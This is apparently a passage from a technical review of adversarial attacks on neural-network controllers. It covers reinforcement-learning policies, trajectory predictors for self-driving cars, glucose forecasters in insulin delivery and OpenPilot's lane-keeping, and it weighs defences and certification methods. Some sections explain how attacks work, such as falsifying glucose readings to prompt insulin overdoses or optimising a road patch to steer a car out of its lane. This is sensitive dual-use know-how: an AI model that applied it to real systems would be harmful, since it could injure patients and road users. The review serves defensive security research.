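The effect of a single sensor error dies out. If the sensor is wrong by ε at one step and correct afterwards, the first process deviates by 0.5ε, then 0.2ε, then 0.08ε. The second recovers more slowly, deviating by 0.5ε, then 0.35ε, then 0.25ε. But if the sensor stays wrong by ε, each step adds a new deviation before the earlier ones have died out, and the process settles at a constant offset equal to the bound.

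The feedback also makes a sustained sensor error hard to notice. In the first process, the controller responds to the false reading by lowering the true level until it settles 0.83ε below the target. The sensor adds ε, so the reported level is only 0.17ε above the target.

### Why a steep controller is fragile

A larger k makes the controller react more strongly to both true and false deviations. The table gives the long-run deviation for b = 1 under a constant error ε and under the worst sequence of errors no larger than ε.

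| a | k | q | Constant error | Worst sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.83ε | 0.83ε |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67ε | 1.67ε |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75ε | 0.75ε |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.94ε | 3.75ε |

When the sensor is correct, the last two controllers each leave 60% of a deviation after one step, but the steeper one allows five times as much harm. It overshoots the target at every step, and an attacker can add to every overshoot by switching the sign of the sensor error each time. A constant error does far less damage to this loop, so an attacker has to plan the sequence of errors to get the full effect.

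A neural network has no single k. Near a given reading, its command changes roughly in proportion to a small change in that reading, and this local slope takes the place of k. Suppose that with correct readings the network leaves at most a fraction r of any deviation after one step, and that its slope is never steeper than Λ. An error of ε then changes the command by at most Λε, and the same sum as before gives a long-run bound of

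b·Λ·ε / (1 − r)

An ordinary performance test gives the network correct readings, so it measures something like r and reveals little about Λ. A network whose output follows the line −0.5x with small, steep ripples may control the process almost as well as the smooth line does. If r stays at about 0.4 while Λ rises from 0.5 to 5, the bound rises from 0.83ε to 8.3ε. The real damage may be smaller, since a ripple can't shift the command by more than its own height, but the ordinary test wouldn't show it.

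### Reinforcement learning with false observations

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. It trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, to earn as much reward as possible. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that small changes to the screen image mislead policies trained on Atari games, and that changes made to mislead one policy can also mislead another trained for the same game.

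*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary reports a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The policy π chooses its action from the false report, but the next state depends on the true state and that action, as in the hand-solved loop. The adversary chooses ν to minimize the expected return.

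Their main theorem limits the loss by how much a false report can change the policy's behaviour:

largest loss of return ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with ŝ in B(s)

D is the total variation distance between the probabilities of the actions under the true and the false report. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common, so it measures the steepness of a policy that chooses at random. The factor α adds up the later consequences:

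α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R

R is the largest absolute reward for a single step, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. For γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800R. But no two returns can differ by more than 200R, so the theorem is informative only when D is below about 0.01. It is pessimistic because α is the same for every policy, even when the loop corrects its own errors. The theorem is more useful for guiding training than as a guarantee.

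Following that guide, the researchers added a training penalty for the largest change in action that any permitted false report could cause. They tested the resulting policies on simulated robots, with observations on a normalised scale and a fixed limit on the error in each value. A humanoid robot with an ordinary policy had an average return of 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, it averaged 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest. An inverted pendulum resembles the loop with a = 1.2 because it falls over without control. Its return fell from 1,000 to 92 under attack with an ordinary policy, but stayed at 1,000 with one version of the penalty.

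The penalty worked much better than training on attacked observations. A one-legged robot trained with attacks on half of its steps had a return of 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. A policy can also become too cautious about its observations. In a three-state example from the same study, a policy that acts at random earns more under attack than the policy that is best without an attack, because false reports can't influence it. Such a policy ignores its sensors, which makes it useless for controlling most processes.

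#### Planning the whole attack

The simplest attacks choose each false observation separately. One picks the observation that changes the current action the most, but this isn't always the most harmful choice, since a large change may be easy to correct at the next step. A better attack first learns to estimate the long-run value of each action, then steers the policy towards low-value actions.

In 2021 several of the same researchers trained an adversary to plan over the whole run (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*). They treated the fixed policy as part of the environment, which makes finding the best sequence of false observations another reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary gains whatever the robot loses. The adversary needs to run the policy many times but doesn't need access to its internals.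 The table gives average returns for ordinary policies on four simulated robots, with the same error limit for every attack on a given robot.

| Attack | Hopper (one leg) | Walker (two legs) | Ant (four legs) | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Largest change of action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Lowest estimated value | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
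| Learned over whole runs | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The negative returns mean that the robot moved away from its goal. An attack that only confuses a robot makes it stumble or stop, but the learned adversary could steer it. Random noise reduced the ant's return by only 7%, so the results for noise are a poor guide to the effect of either kind of attack.

The stronger, learned attack also lowered the returns of policies that had seemed robust. The ant trained with the 2020 penalty had a return of 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack, but 2,511 under the learned one. Pasikhani and colleagues' message-delaying agents, which worked on a physical plant in 2026, were also trained by trial and error.

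A steep neural network is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also built a small grid world in which the agent looks up its action in a table instead of using a network. An adversary that could falsify the agent's position only by reporting a neighbouring cell made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered past observations and actions, computed for that particular adversary, achieved a nearly perfect score. The agent's past moves can rule out a false position that would be plausible by itself.

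Their defence therefore gives the policy a memory and alternates between training the policy and training the adversary, so that each adapts to the other. Combined with the earlier penalty, this gave the ant a return of 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest of six attacks. The half-cheetah's returns were 6,157 and 4,806. The hopper's return still fell by almost half, from 3,291 to 1,772.

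Both studies gave the attacker more access than an intruder in a plant would usually have. The attacker could change every value in the observation at every step (111 values for the ant). Each value could also vary independently within a range around its true value, so a joint's reported position could change while its reported speed was zero. A rule that compares speeds with changes in position would exclude many of these false observations. It is unclear how much protection this would give, since the attacks on power grids and water plants often produced harmful readings that obeyed such rules.

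### Attackers who can only move

A robot observes the movements of nearby drivers and pedestrians, so they can influence its observations even though they can't edit them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether movement alone can defeat a learned controller. In one of its simulated games, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner observes its own body and the positions of the blocker's joints. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it by reinforcement learning, for less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner.

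The new adversarial blocker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversarial blocker never stood up and instead fell to the ground in a contorted position. The runner could easily have passed it, but fell over without being touched. To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced the blocker's observed position with a fixed value, so the runner could no longer see it. The blind runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but its losses against the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. In the hand-solved loop, blinding the runner corresponds to setting the slope for those inputs to zero, which removes useful information as well as the attacker's influence.

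Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games. The number of inputs that the attacker controls may matter more. In a sumo game, the attack was much less effective between four-legged robots, where the opponent's position consists of 15 numbers, than between humanoids, where it consists of 24. But the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so this comparison doesn't prove that the number of inputs made the difference.

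Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had before that training. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the training may have removed the original weakness and left a more ordinary one.

In these games, one side's loss was the other's gain. Driving is different, because a car that always yields can be exploited even if its policy is excellent. For example, any driver can force a careful car to brake by swerving in front of it. An attacker whose driving looks normal is more worrying for road safety.

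### Trajectories a real car can drive

A self-driving car usually has a trajectory predictor, a model that uses the recent positions of nearby vehicles to forecast where they will go over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path that avoids the forecast positions. An attacker who drives one of those vehicles supplies part of the predictor's input, but is limited to motions that a real car can make.

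Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the positions in recorded trajectories by up to 1 metre, a limit small enough that a car in the middle of its lane would stay in that lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If a perturbation broke a limit, the algorithm scaled the whole perturbation down until it met the limits. Across ten combinations of models and datasets, the average prediction error rose by 167%, and 62% of the attacks shifted the prediction by more than half a lane's width.

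It is harder to mislead a series of predictions than a single one. On one city dataset, 54% of the attacks on a single prediction shifted it by more than half a lane's width, but only 22% did so when one trajectory had to mislead every prediction for three seconds. Each recorded position is then an input to several predictions, so the attacker can't choose the best position for each prediction separately. Limiting the trajectory's deviation to 0.2 metres instead of 1 metre reduced the share for single predictions to 27%.

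The attack can still affect how the car drives. In one scenario, a vehicle in the next lane drove almost straight, but the predictor forecast that it would cut in. The planner responded by braking at 12 m/s², probably harder than most road cars can. The researchers also reproduced the attack in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Training on randomly perturbed trajectories and smoothing the input reduced the braking in the cut-in scenario from 12 to 6 m/s². On average, this defence lowered the prediction error under attack by 26% but raised the error without an attack by 11%.

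#### Better limits, and a better search

Limits taken from a dataset may not describe a real car. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest acceleration in one widely used dataset is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. The dataset records positions only twice a second, so an error of half a metre in one position changes the computed acceleration by 4 m/s².

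Their method, AdvDO, searches over the driver's actions instead of the positions. It first reconstructs a smooth, densely sampled trajectory through the recorded points. The attacker then adjusts the acceleration and path curvature at each moment, within a real vehicle's limits, and a simple car model computes the resulting speeds, headings and positions. The attacker on the power grid similarly chose some readings freely and calculated the rest from the circuit laws. Because the car model is differentiable, the search can follow the gradient of the prediction error back to the driver's actions. Extra terms in the loss discourage collisions and keep the path close to the original.

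The table compares AdvDO with the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues. It gives the average prediction error in metres for two predictors that also use a road map.

| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Older attack, limits from the dataset | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Older attack, limits of a real vehicle | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO, present motion unchanged | 2.23 | 2.48 |
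| AdvDO | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The older attack hardly worked under realistic limits. AdvDO obeyed the same kind of limits and caused more error than the older attack had with loose ones. The older search was evidently too weak for the tighter constraints, so its poor results don't show that the laws of motion protect the predictor.

Some of AdvDO's advantage comes from changing how the attacker's car is moving when the prediction is made. When the car's altered history had to end with its original motion, AdvDO achieved only between a quarter and a half of the increase in error. If the car's current motion has changed, a different forecast may be correct, so measuring error against the original future can exaggerate the predictor's mistake. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) tests the predictor more fairly by constraining the attacker's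 planned future as well as the observed past, so that the whole trajectory remains drivable and consistent with the original manoeuvre.

Cao and colleagues also connected the predictor to two planners and ran 150 scenes. When the car followed a six-second plan without revising it, the attack caused 26 collisions under a rule-based planner and 10 under one that optimises its path. When the car replanned every half second, the collisions fell to 12 and 7. Under the optimising planner, the car left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and 23 with it. Feedback probably accounts for much of the improvement, since a new plan can correct an earlier mistake. But the attacker also had a harder task in the replanning test, which required misleading several predictions in a row. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake to avoid a crash.

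Training on realistic attacks helps the predictor. In a second study, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) improved performance under attack by 46%, while performance on ordinary data became 3% worse. In the AdvDO experiments, training on the older, less realistic attack gave much worse protection.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

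All of these defences have been tested only against known attacks, and the next attack may be stronger. A certificate covers every error up to a stated size. Tests and certification can give very different results. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one policy for the video game Pong kept a perfect score under attack, but the researchers could not certify that any of its actions would stay the same under all errors of that size.

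Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such a certificate into the choice of action. Their method applies to a trained network that estimates Q(s, u), the future reward from taking action u in state s. An ordinary policy takes the action with the highest value for the reported state y. The certified policy considers every true state that could lie behind the report:

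Q_L(y, u) = min Q(s, u) over all s within ε of y

The certified policy then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. Suppose a robot approaches a pedestrian. Driving straight on has a value of 10 for the reported position, but only 2 for another position within the sensor's error. Turning aside has a value of 8 for the reported position and at least 6 for every position within the error. An ordinary policy would drive straight on, but the certified policy turns because turning has the better worst case. Each sensor can have its own error bound ε, since an error of 0.1 in an angle isn't equivalent to an error of 0.1 in a distance.

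Finding the exact minimum is too slow for most robots, so the method computes a lower bound on it. The exact minimum is hard to find because many of the network's units output zero for a negative input z and pass on a positive one unchanged. If a unit's input could be anywhere from −1 to 3, its output lies between the straight lines 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). Replacing each unit whose input could be negative or positive with two such lines lets a computer quickly carry the range of possible inputs through the network. An earlier version of this technique checked a small image classifier in under 200 milliseconds per image, which would suit a slow robot but not a fast control loop.

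The policy may be too cautious and avoid a safe action, because the lines enclose outputs that the real unit can't produce and this slack builds up from layer to layer. The certificate also concerns the network's own estimates. If training has led the network to assign a high value to a dangerous state, the lower bound on that value is correct but useless. The basic method also chooses from a fixed list of actions, whereas a valve or a steering wheel can take any position in a range.

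### Following every possible state

Certifying each action separately does not show where the loop will end up. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by computing reachable sets. It starts from a set of possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the process could be in one step later, for every permitted sensor error and disturbance. Repeating this gives a sequence of sets. If the last set lies inside the goal and none touches a forbidden region, the loop is safe for that number of steps.

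For the loop with a = 0.9, b = 1 and k = 0.5, suppose the sensor error is at most ε = 0.1 and the starting deviation is at most 1. Each step multiplies the largest possible deviation by 0.4 and adds 0.05, so it falls to 0.45, 0.23 and 0.14, and eventually approaches 0.083, which is again 0.83ε.

A cruder calculation might allow any command between −0.55 and 0.55 in any state. The deviation could then be 0.9 + 0.55 = 1.45 after one step and 2.08 after two. This estimate grows without limit, although the real loop is stable, because it allows for a controller that pushes the process up when the level is already too high. Everett and colleagues avoid this by bounding the command with straight lines that depend on the reading, so that high readings stay paired with low commands. They also split a large starting set into smaller pieces, since the bounds are tighter on each piece.

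Their method reduced the overestimate by a factor of five and the computing time by a factor of 150 compared with Reach-SDP, an earlier method that solves a more demanding optimisation problem. The researchers applied it to a quadrotor and to a system with 270 state variables. These bounds can still be too loose for avoiding obstacles. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) starts from the obstacle and works back to the states from which the controlled system would hit it. This approach certified a simplified model of a ground robot in a case where the forward calculation failed.

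Both calculations need a trustworthy model of the process and a limit, ε, on the sensor error. The limit is reasonable for noise, but an intruder on a plant's network can report any number. Another part of the system therefore has to enforce ε, for example a second sensor on a separate connection and a rule that rejects readings when the two sensors disagree by too much. According to the formula for the hand-solved loop, the rule must keep sensor errors below 0.6 metres if the process with a = 1.2 is to stay within 1 metre of its target.

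## Insulin delivery: a slow loop with a human body in it

In the loop solved by hand, each command took full effect at the next step, but a dose of insulin can take up to six hours to absorb and can't be withdrawn once the pump has delivered it. People with type 1 diabetes depend on these doses because their bodies no longer make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood. Too little insulin can kill in days, but too much can kill in hours by causing severe hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. Attackers in studies of glucose forecasting therefore usually raise the reported glucose so that the system recommends insulin to someone who doesn't need it.

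### The loop and its limits

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical automated system. A sensor under the skin, called a continuous glucose monitor, sends a reading every five minutes. A predictor estimates where glucose is heading, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Some designs add a safety monitor, which checks each command against the patient's condition and blocks those that look dangerous. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) gives the usual clinical limits, which define glucose as low below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and high above 180.

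Five minutes is plenty of time to compute an attack, so the sampling period hardly limits the attacker. The body does limit the attacker, because glucose changes gradually and a sudden jump between two readings suggests a fault or a forgery.

The delay in absorption also makes false readings more dangerous. One dose can stay partly active through the next 72 readings, so the controller has to track the insulin it has already given to avoid dosing again for the same high reading before the first dose has worked. Normally, the controller then stops dosing as the readings fall. If an attacker keeps the readings high, the controller never receives that signal, and the sensor shows high glucose when it should warn of low glucose.

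According to Venugopalan and colleagues, no automated insulin system used a deep neural network in 2024, because a wrong output could be lethal and it was hard to check how the network had reached it. The experiments below therefore attack either models that researchers have proposed for such systems or substitutes for the confidential models in apps that recommend doses.

### False readings into a forecaster

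*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) attacks a published LSTM network that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The black-box attacker intercepts the wireless link between the sensor and the patient's phone and can alter only the sensor's readings, but can also read the records of meals, insulin doses and finger-prick measurements stored on the phone.

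The researchers used eight weeks of recordings from each of six real patients. A search program chose altered readings between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL for one who had recently eaten. The upper limit was the highest value in the dataset. The table gives the share of cases in which the network forecast high glucose although the patient's glucose was normal or low.

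| True glucose and patient | Fasting attack | After-meal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, most resistant patient | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal, most vulnerable patient | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low, most resistant patient | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low, most vulnerable patient | 100% | 100% |

The limits on the altered readings made the attack fairly easy. Every altered reading was already at or above the threshold for "high", so a forecaster that repeated the last reading would have failed almost every time. The network did better than that for some patients, presumably because it gave weight to their earlier readings, meals and doses. The attack exploits the forecaster's reliance on its sensor more than any weakness specific to neural networks. The fasting figures also exaggerate the danger, because a fasting forecast of 126 mg/dL counts as a successful attack even though it is well below the usual limit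 of 180.

Elnawawy and colleagues write that such errors could cause a fatal overdose, but they measured only wrong forecasts and did not calculate insulin doses. They also used recorded data, in which the patient's glucose can't respond to the insulin that the attack would have triggered.

#### What a rate limit would add

The study limited the range of each reading but stated no limit on the change from one reading to the next. A jump from 80 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes would satisfy the range. Suppose a filter rejects any change faster than 3 mg/dL per minute, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each reading can then differ from the last by at most 15. With a starting value G₀, the attacker needs more than

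(180 − G₀) / 15

readings to report high glucose. From 100 mg/dL this takes six readings, or 30 minutes. From 65, where the patient is already low, it takes eight readings, or 40 minutes. The filter also slows the attacker's exit, because an abrupt return to the true values would expose the forgery.

The delay may be much shorter if the target is a forecaster. Suppose the forecaster extends the latest change in a straight line for 30 minutes, which is six more readings. One false reading of 115 after a true 100 gives a forecast of 115 + 6 × 15 = 205 mg/dL. The attacker succeeds in five minutes without ever reporting high glucose. To prevent this, the filter would have to reject changes above about 11 mg/dL per reading, which might also reject real rises after a meal. The filter also does little to protect a low-glucose alarm, because a single false step from 65 to 80 mg/dL silences it.

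A rate limit also misses a false offset that builds up slowly and then stays constant. As in the hand-solved loop, the controller would keep the true glucose level too low. An occasional finger-prick test could reveal the error. The attacker can't alter those measurements in the threat model of Elnawawy and colleagues, so they could serve as the independent second sensor needed to bound the error.

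### Whose normal data should train the detector?

A follow-up study, *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), extended the attack to recorded data from 12 patients and added anomaly detectors in front of the forecaster. One patient's glucose was often high even without an attack, so a detector trained on all the patients' data learned to accept high values and missed many false readings.

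The researchers tried training the detectors only on the three patients whom the attack had affected least. To find them, they scored each attack by the squared change in the forecast, multiplied by a severity weight. The weight was 64 for turning a low forecast into a high one and 32 for turning a normal forecast into a high one. This score comes closer to measuring harm than a plain success rate, but the researchers had no access to specialists and set the weights themselves. Selective training raised recall by 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another. A third detector already missed no attacks, and still missed none with a quarter of the training data.

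In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added attack examples from the less vulnerable patients to the training data. They also tested the method on models that predict death or sepsis from hospital records. Across the three datasets, average recall rose by 16.2% against a black-box attack and by 3.93% against a white-box one. The white-box attacker knew the predictor but not the detector, and did not try to evade it. The coordinate descent attack on the water networks suggests that this assumption can matter a lot.

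False alarms are another concern. The researchers set several detectors to treat about half of their training records as abnormal. That suits a training set in which half of the records are attacks, but they used the same setting for the comparison detectors trained only on normal data. On similar data, such a detector would flag about half of all normal readings, or about 144 a day at five-minute intervals. In the proposed system, the patient may review a flagged reading and the sensor may measure again, but no patient would review 144 readings a day. Those baseline detectors are therefore far from ready for patients, though the comparison is useful for choosing training data.

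### Medical rules in the training loss

A safety monitor, unlike a forecaster, predicts whether a controller's command will lead to dangerously low or high glucose. It bases the prediction on recent sensor readings and the controller's commands. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tests whether medical rules make learned monitors harder to mislead. One rule marks a command as unsafe if glucose is below 70 mg/dL and the controller doesn't stop insulin. Another marks it as unsafe if glucose is below target and falling while the controller increases the dose.

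The rules enter through an extra term in the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + w · |y − r|

Here y is the monitor's estimate of the probability that the command is unsafe, r is 1 if any rule marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w sets the weight of the rules. Training uses both the labels and the rules, and when they disagree, the result depends on w. Suppose a command is labeled "safe" but a rule marks it as unsafe. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the total loss is −ln(1 − y) + w(1 − y). If w is 1 or less, the loss is lowest at y = 0, which matches the label. If w is 2, it is lowest at y = 0.5, so the monitor learns to rate the command as equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

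Zhou and colleagues generated all their data by running two insulin controllers in closed loop, each with its own glucose simulator, on a total of 20 simulated patient profiles. They compared an LSTM with a simpler network that has no memory of earlier inputs. The table gives F₁ scores on unaltered data.

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
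| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules helped the weaker network but made the stronger one less accurate, probably because the rules alone were much less accurate than the LSTM, so the extra term sometimes pulled it away from a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method doesn't reduce accuracy.

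The researchers then altered the monitor's inputs in two ways. They added random noise to the sensor readings only, with a standard deviation up to that of the data, and they used a single-step gradient attack to alter both readings and commands. In one example, a tiny change turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with more than 99.9%. Training with the rules reduced the share of changed verdicts by up to 22.2% on average under noise and up to 54.2% under the gradient attack.

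These are substantial reductions, but the measure counts every changed verdict equally, whether it is a missed danger or a false alarm. A missed danger harms the patient only if the controller issues a bad command at the same time. The simulators produced the data in a closed loop, but the researchers altered the monitor's inputs afterward and measured only its wrong predictions, not the resulting doses or glucose levels. They also didn't test stronger, multi-step gradient attacks.

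#### Rules that repair the input

*LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026), a newer study, casts doubt on how far rules in the training loss can protect a forecaster. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this value stays within these limits for the next hour". The method first moves suspicious readings towards the nearest values that satisfy the rules. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, produces a second estimate, and the method blends the two. The forecaster receives the blended readings, and a similar step then corrects its forecast.

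The tests used city traffic and air quality data and drone flights, but no medical data. The table gives the mean squared forecast error on the city data, in standardised units. In the replay attack, old readings replace the second half of the input.

| Forecaster | No attack | Replay | Strong gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.154 | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Rules in the training loss only | 0.164 | 0.551 | 0.317 |
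| Adversarial training | 0.172 | 0.459 | 0.226 |
| LOGIC-DIFF | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.197 |

Rules in the training loss alone made almost no difference here. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Zhou and colleagues' rules directly address what the monitor has to detect, whether a command is unsafe, whereas rules about the shape of a traffic curve still allow many wrong forecasts. Removing the rules from the input repair also did more damage than removing them from the training loss, which suggests that the rules matter most when applied while the system is running.

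The diffusion model's contribution is less clear. For a version that only enforces the rules, An and colleagues report errors of about 0.32 under one gradient attack in their text, but 0.22 to 0.28 in their table. If the table is right, enforcing the rules alone can do about as well as adversarial training. Their tests against attackers who adapt to the defence also favoured the defender, because they set the repair limits for each input from its unaltered version, which a working system under attack wouldn't have.

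One of their rule types limits how far the average can rise between neighbouring time windows, like the rate limit on glucose. Loose or missing rules did little harm in their experiments, but rules that were too tight or wrong noticeably worsened the forecasts. In an insulin system, a similar rule that limited falls too tightly could cause a real drop in glucose to be "corrected" as if it were an error, and the pump might keep delivering insulin to a patient who urgently needs it to stop.

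### From a wrong forecast to a dose

Researchers are developing ways to test glucose forecasters by the consequences of their forecasts. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), for example, provides evaluation code and a simulated dataset of interventions for assessing forecasters before closed-loop trials. GlucOS instead limits the effect of a wrong forecast.

GlucOS runs two dosing models side by side. A learned model anticipates meals and doses early, while a simple model reacts only to present glucose and the insulin already in the body. Over a long enough period, any two correct models should deliver about the same total, because food determines how much insulin the body needs. The system therefore adds up the difference between them over the past three hours and requires

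Σ (learned dose − simple dose) ≤ 3 hours of background insulin

Background insulin is the steady supply a person needs even without eating. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the learned model can exceed the simple model's total dose by at most 3 units. If it is already 2.5 units over, the system caps its next request at 0.5 units above the simple model's dose. If the expected meal never comes, the glucose the body produces on its own gradually uses up the excess insulin. The limit works whatever the cause of the error, so it doesn't depend on knowing the attack or the learned model's internals.

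Venugopalan and colleagues tested GlucOS against a malicious dosing algorithm in closed-loop simulation, and it kept glucose control safe. This test comes much closer to measuring a system-level effect than counting wrong forecasts does, but the patients under attack were simulated. Seven people have also used GlucOS to manage their diabetes, which shows that the design is practical in ordinary use but not that it withstands attacks on real patients.

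The protection depends on genuine glucose sensor readings, which the researchers assume. Both dosing models use these readings, so a false high reading raises the simple model's dose too, and the system then measures the learned model's excess from a baseline that is already too high. Elnawawy and colleagues study an attacker who falsifies this input. Venugopalan and colleagues do consider someone who influences the readings without touching the sensor, by serving the patient food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate. Those readings are accurate and physiologically plausible, so there is no basis for filtering them out, but the limit on the learned model's dose still applies.

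GlucOS also compares the body's observed response to insulin with the expected one, and treats a large discrepancy as a sign of serious failure. This check resembles the invariants in water plants. It might expose false glucose readings that keep rising after a dose that should have lowered them. But a meal the patient forgot to record could produce the same pattern, so the check would have to tolerate some discrepancies, and an attacker could exploit that tolerance.

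## Driver assistance: attacks on steering and braking

A car that steers wrongly can leave its lane in under a second. Driver-assistance systems steer, accelerate and brake on their own but rely on the driver to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. An attacker therefore has to cause harm before the driver reacts, and often before a separate emergency braking system does.

### OpenPilot as a test subject

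Much of the detailed evidence comes from studies of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Owners add it to an ordinary car by mounting a device with a camera behind the windscreen and connecting it to the car's electronics. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* that it has more than 10,000 active users and supports over 250 car models. Researchers favour it because it is the only system of this kind on the market with public source code. It is unknown whether the same attacks work on Tesla's or General Motors' systems.

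Every 50 milliseconds, a neural network processes a camera frame and estimates the lane lines, a suitable path, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. It also receives features from the previous frame, which steadies its estimates. A planner combines the lane lines and the path, giving more weight to those the network assigns higher confidence, and calculates a steering angle. To set the speed, it compares several plans and picks the slowest and safest. If the car has radar, a Kalman filter combines the radar and camera distances, weighting each measurement according to its expected noise.

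Further limits apply before a command reaches the car. In the version that researchers attacked in 2020, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. Another check limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². OpenPilot also uses a camera to detect and alert drivers who look away, but the experiments below assume an attentive driver and don't test this feature. Some car models lose their own emergency braking when OpenPilot is installed.

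### A road patch that bends the lane

In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues tested whether a printed patch on the road could make OpenPilot steer a car out of its lane. Their main target was version 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They assumed an attacker who knows the software in full and has recorded one drive along the target road, but has no access to the victim's car.

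The steering limit makes fooling the network in a single frame almost harmless. The car adjusts its steering five times between frames, so one frame can change the angle by at most 1.25°. At 45 miles per hour, this moves the car sideways about 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives, so the patch must fool the network in many frames in a row.

The camera's frames depend on how the attack has already moved the car. Once the car turns left, the camera records the patch from farther left and at a different angle. A patch designed only for the view from the middle of the lane may stop working as soon as the car starts to turn.

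#### Simulating the drive during the search

Sato and colleagues solved this problem by simulating the car's motion while they searched for the pattern. Write P for the patch and Sₜ for the car's position, heading and speed at frame t. Three calculations repeat for every frame:

- Xₜ = view(P, Sₜ) gives the camera image from the car's present position.
- τₜ = steer(Xₜ, Sₜ) gives OpenPilot's steering command for that image.
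- Sₜ₊₁ = move(Sₜ, τₜ) gives the car's next position.

To produce the images, the researchers converted each recorded frame into a view from above and inserted the patch. They then shifted and rotated the result to match the car's new position, and converted it back to the driver's view. They calculated the car's motion with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and needs only a few of the car's dimensions.

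The steering calculation isn't differentiable, so the search algorithm instead maximises the slope of OpenPilot's planned path, which bends the path to one side. In each round, it averages the gradients from all frames, updates the patch and simulates the drive again. It treats the car's route as fixed when it computes the gradients, and the next simulation corrects the route.

Accounting for the car's motion made the attack much more successful. A standard method for physical attacks optimises the patch for random positions and angles around a single frame. With the longest patch tested, it succeeded in 50% of scenarios, while the new method succeeded in all of them. With a patch a third as long, the standard method succeeded in 0% and the new method in 66%. The redesigned stop-sign attacks of 2023 also improved because they accounted for the car's motion.

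#### A pattern that passes for dirt

The patch also had to look harmless to a driver. The search could only lighten an asphalt-coloured background in shades of grey, and every spot had to stay darker than a lane line. In the main tests, the search could alter at most half of the patch, and a penalty on the total change kept the pattern faint. Where the patch covered real lane lines, the researchers redrew them in the same place so that a person would still see the correct lane.

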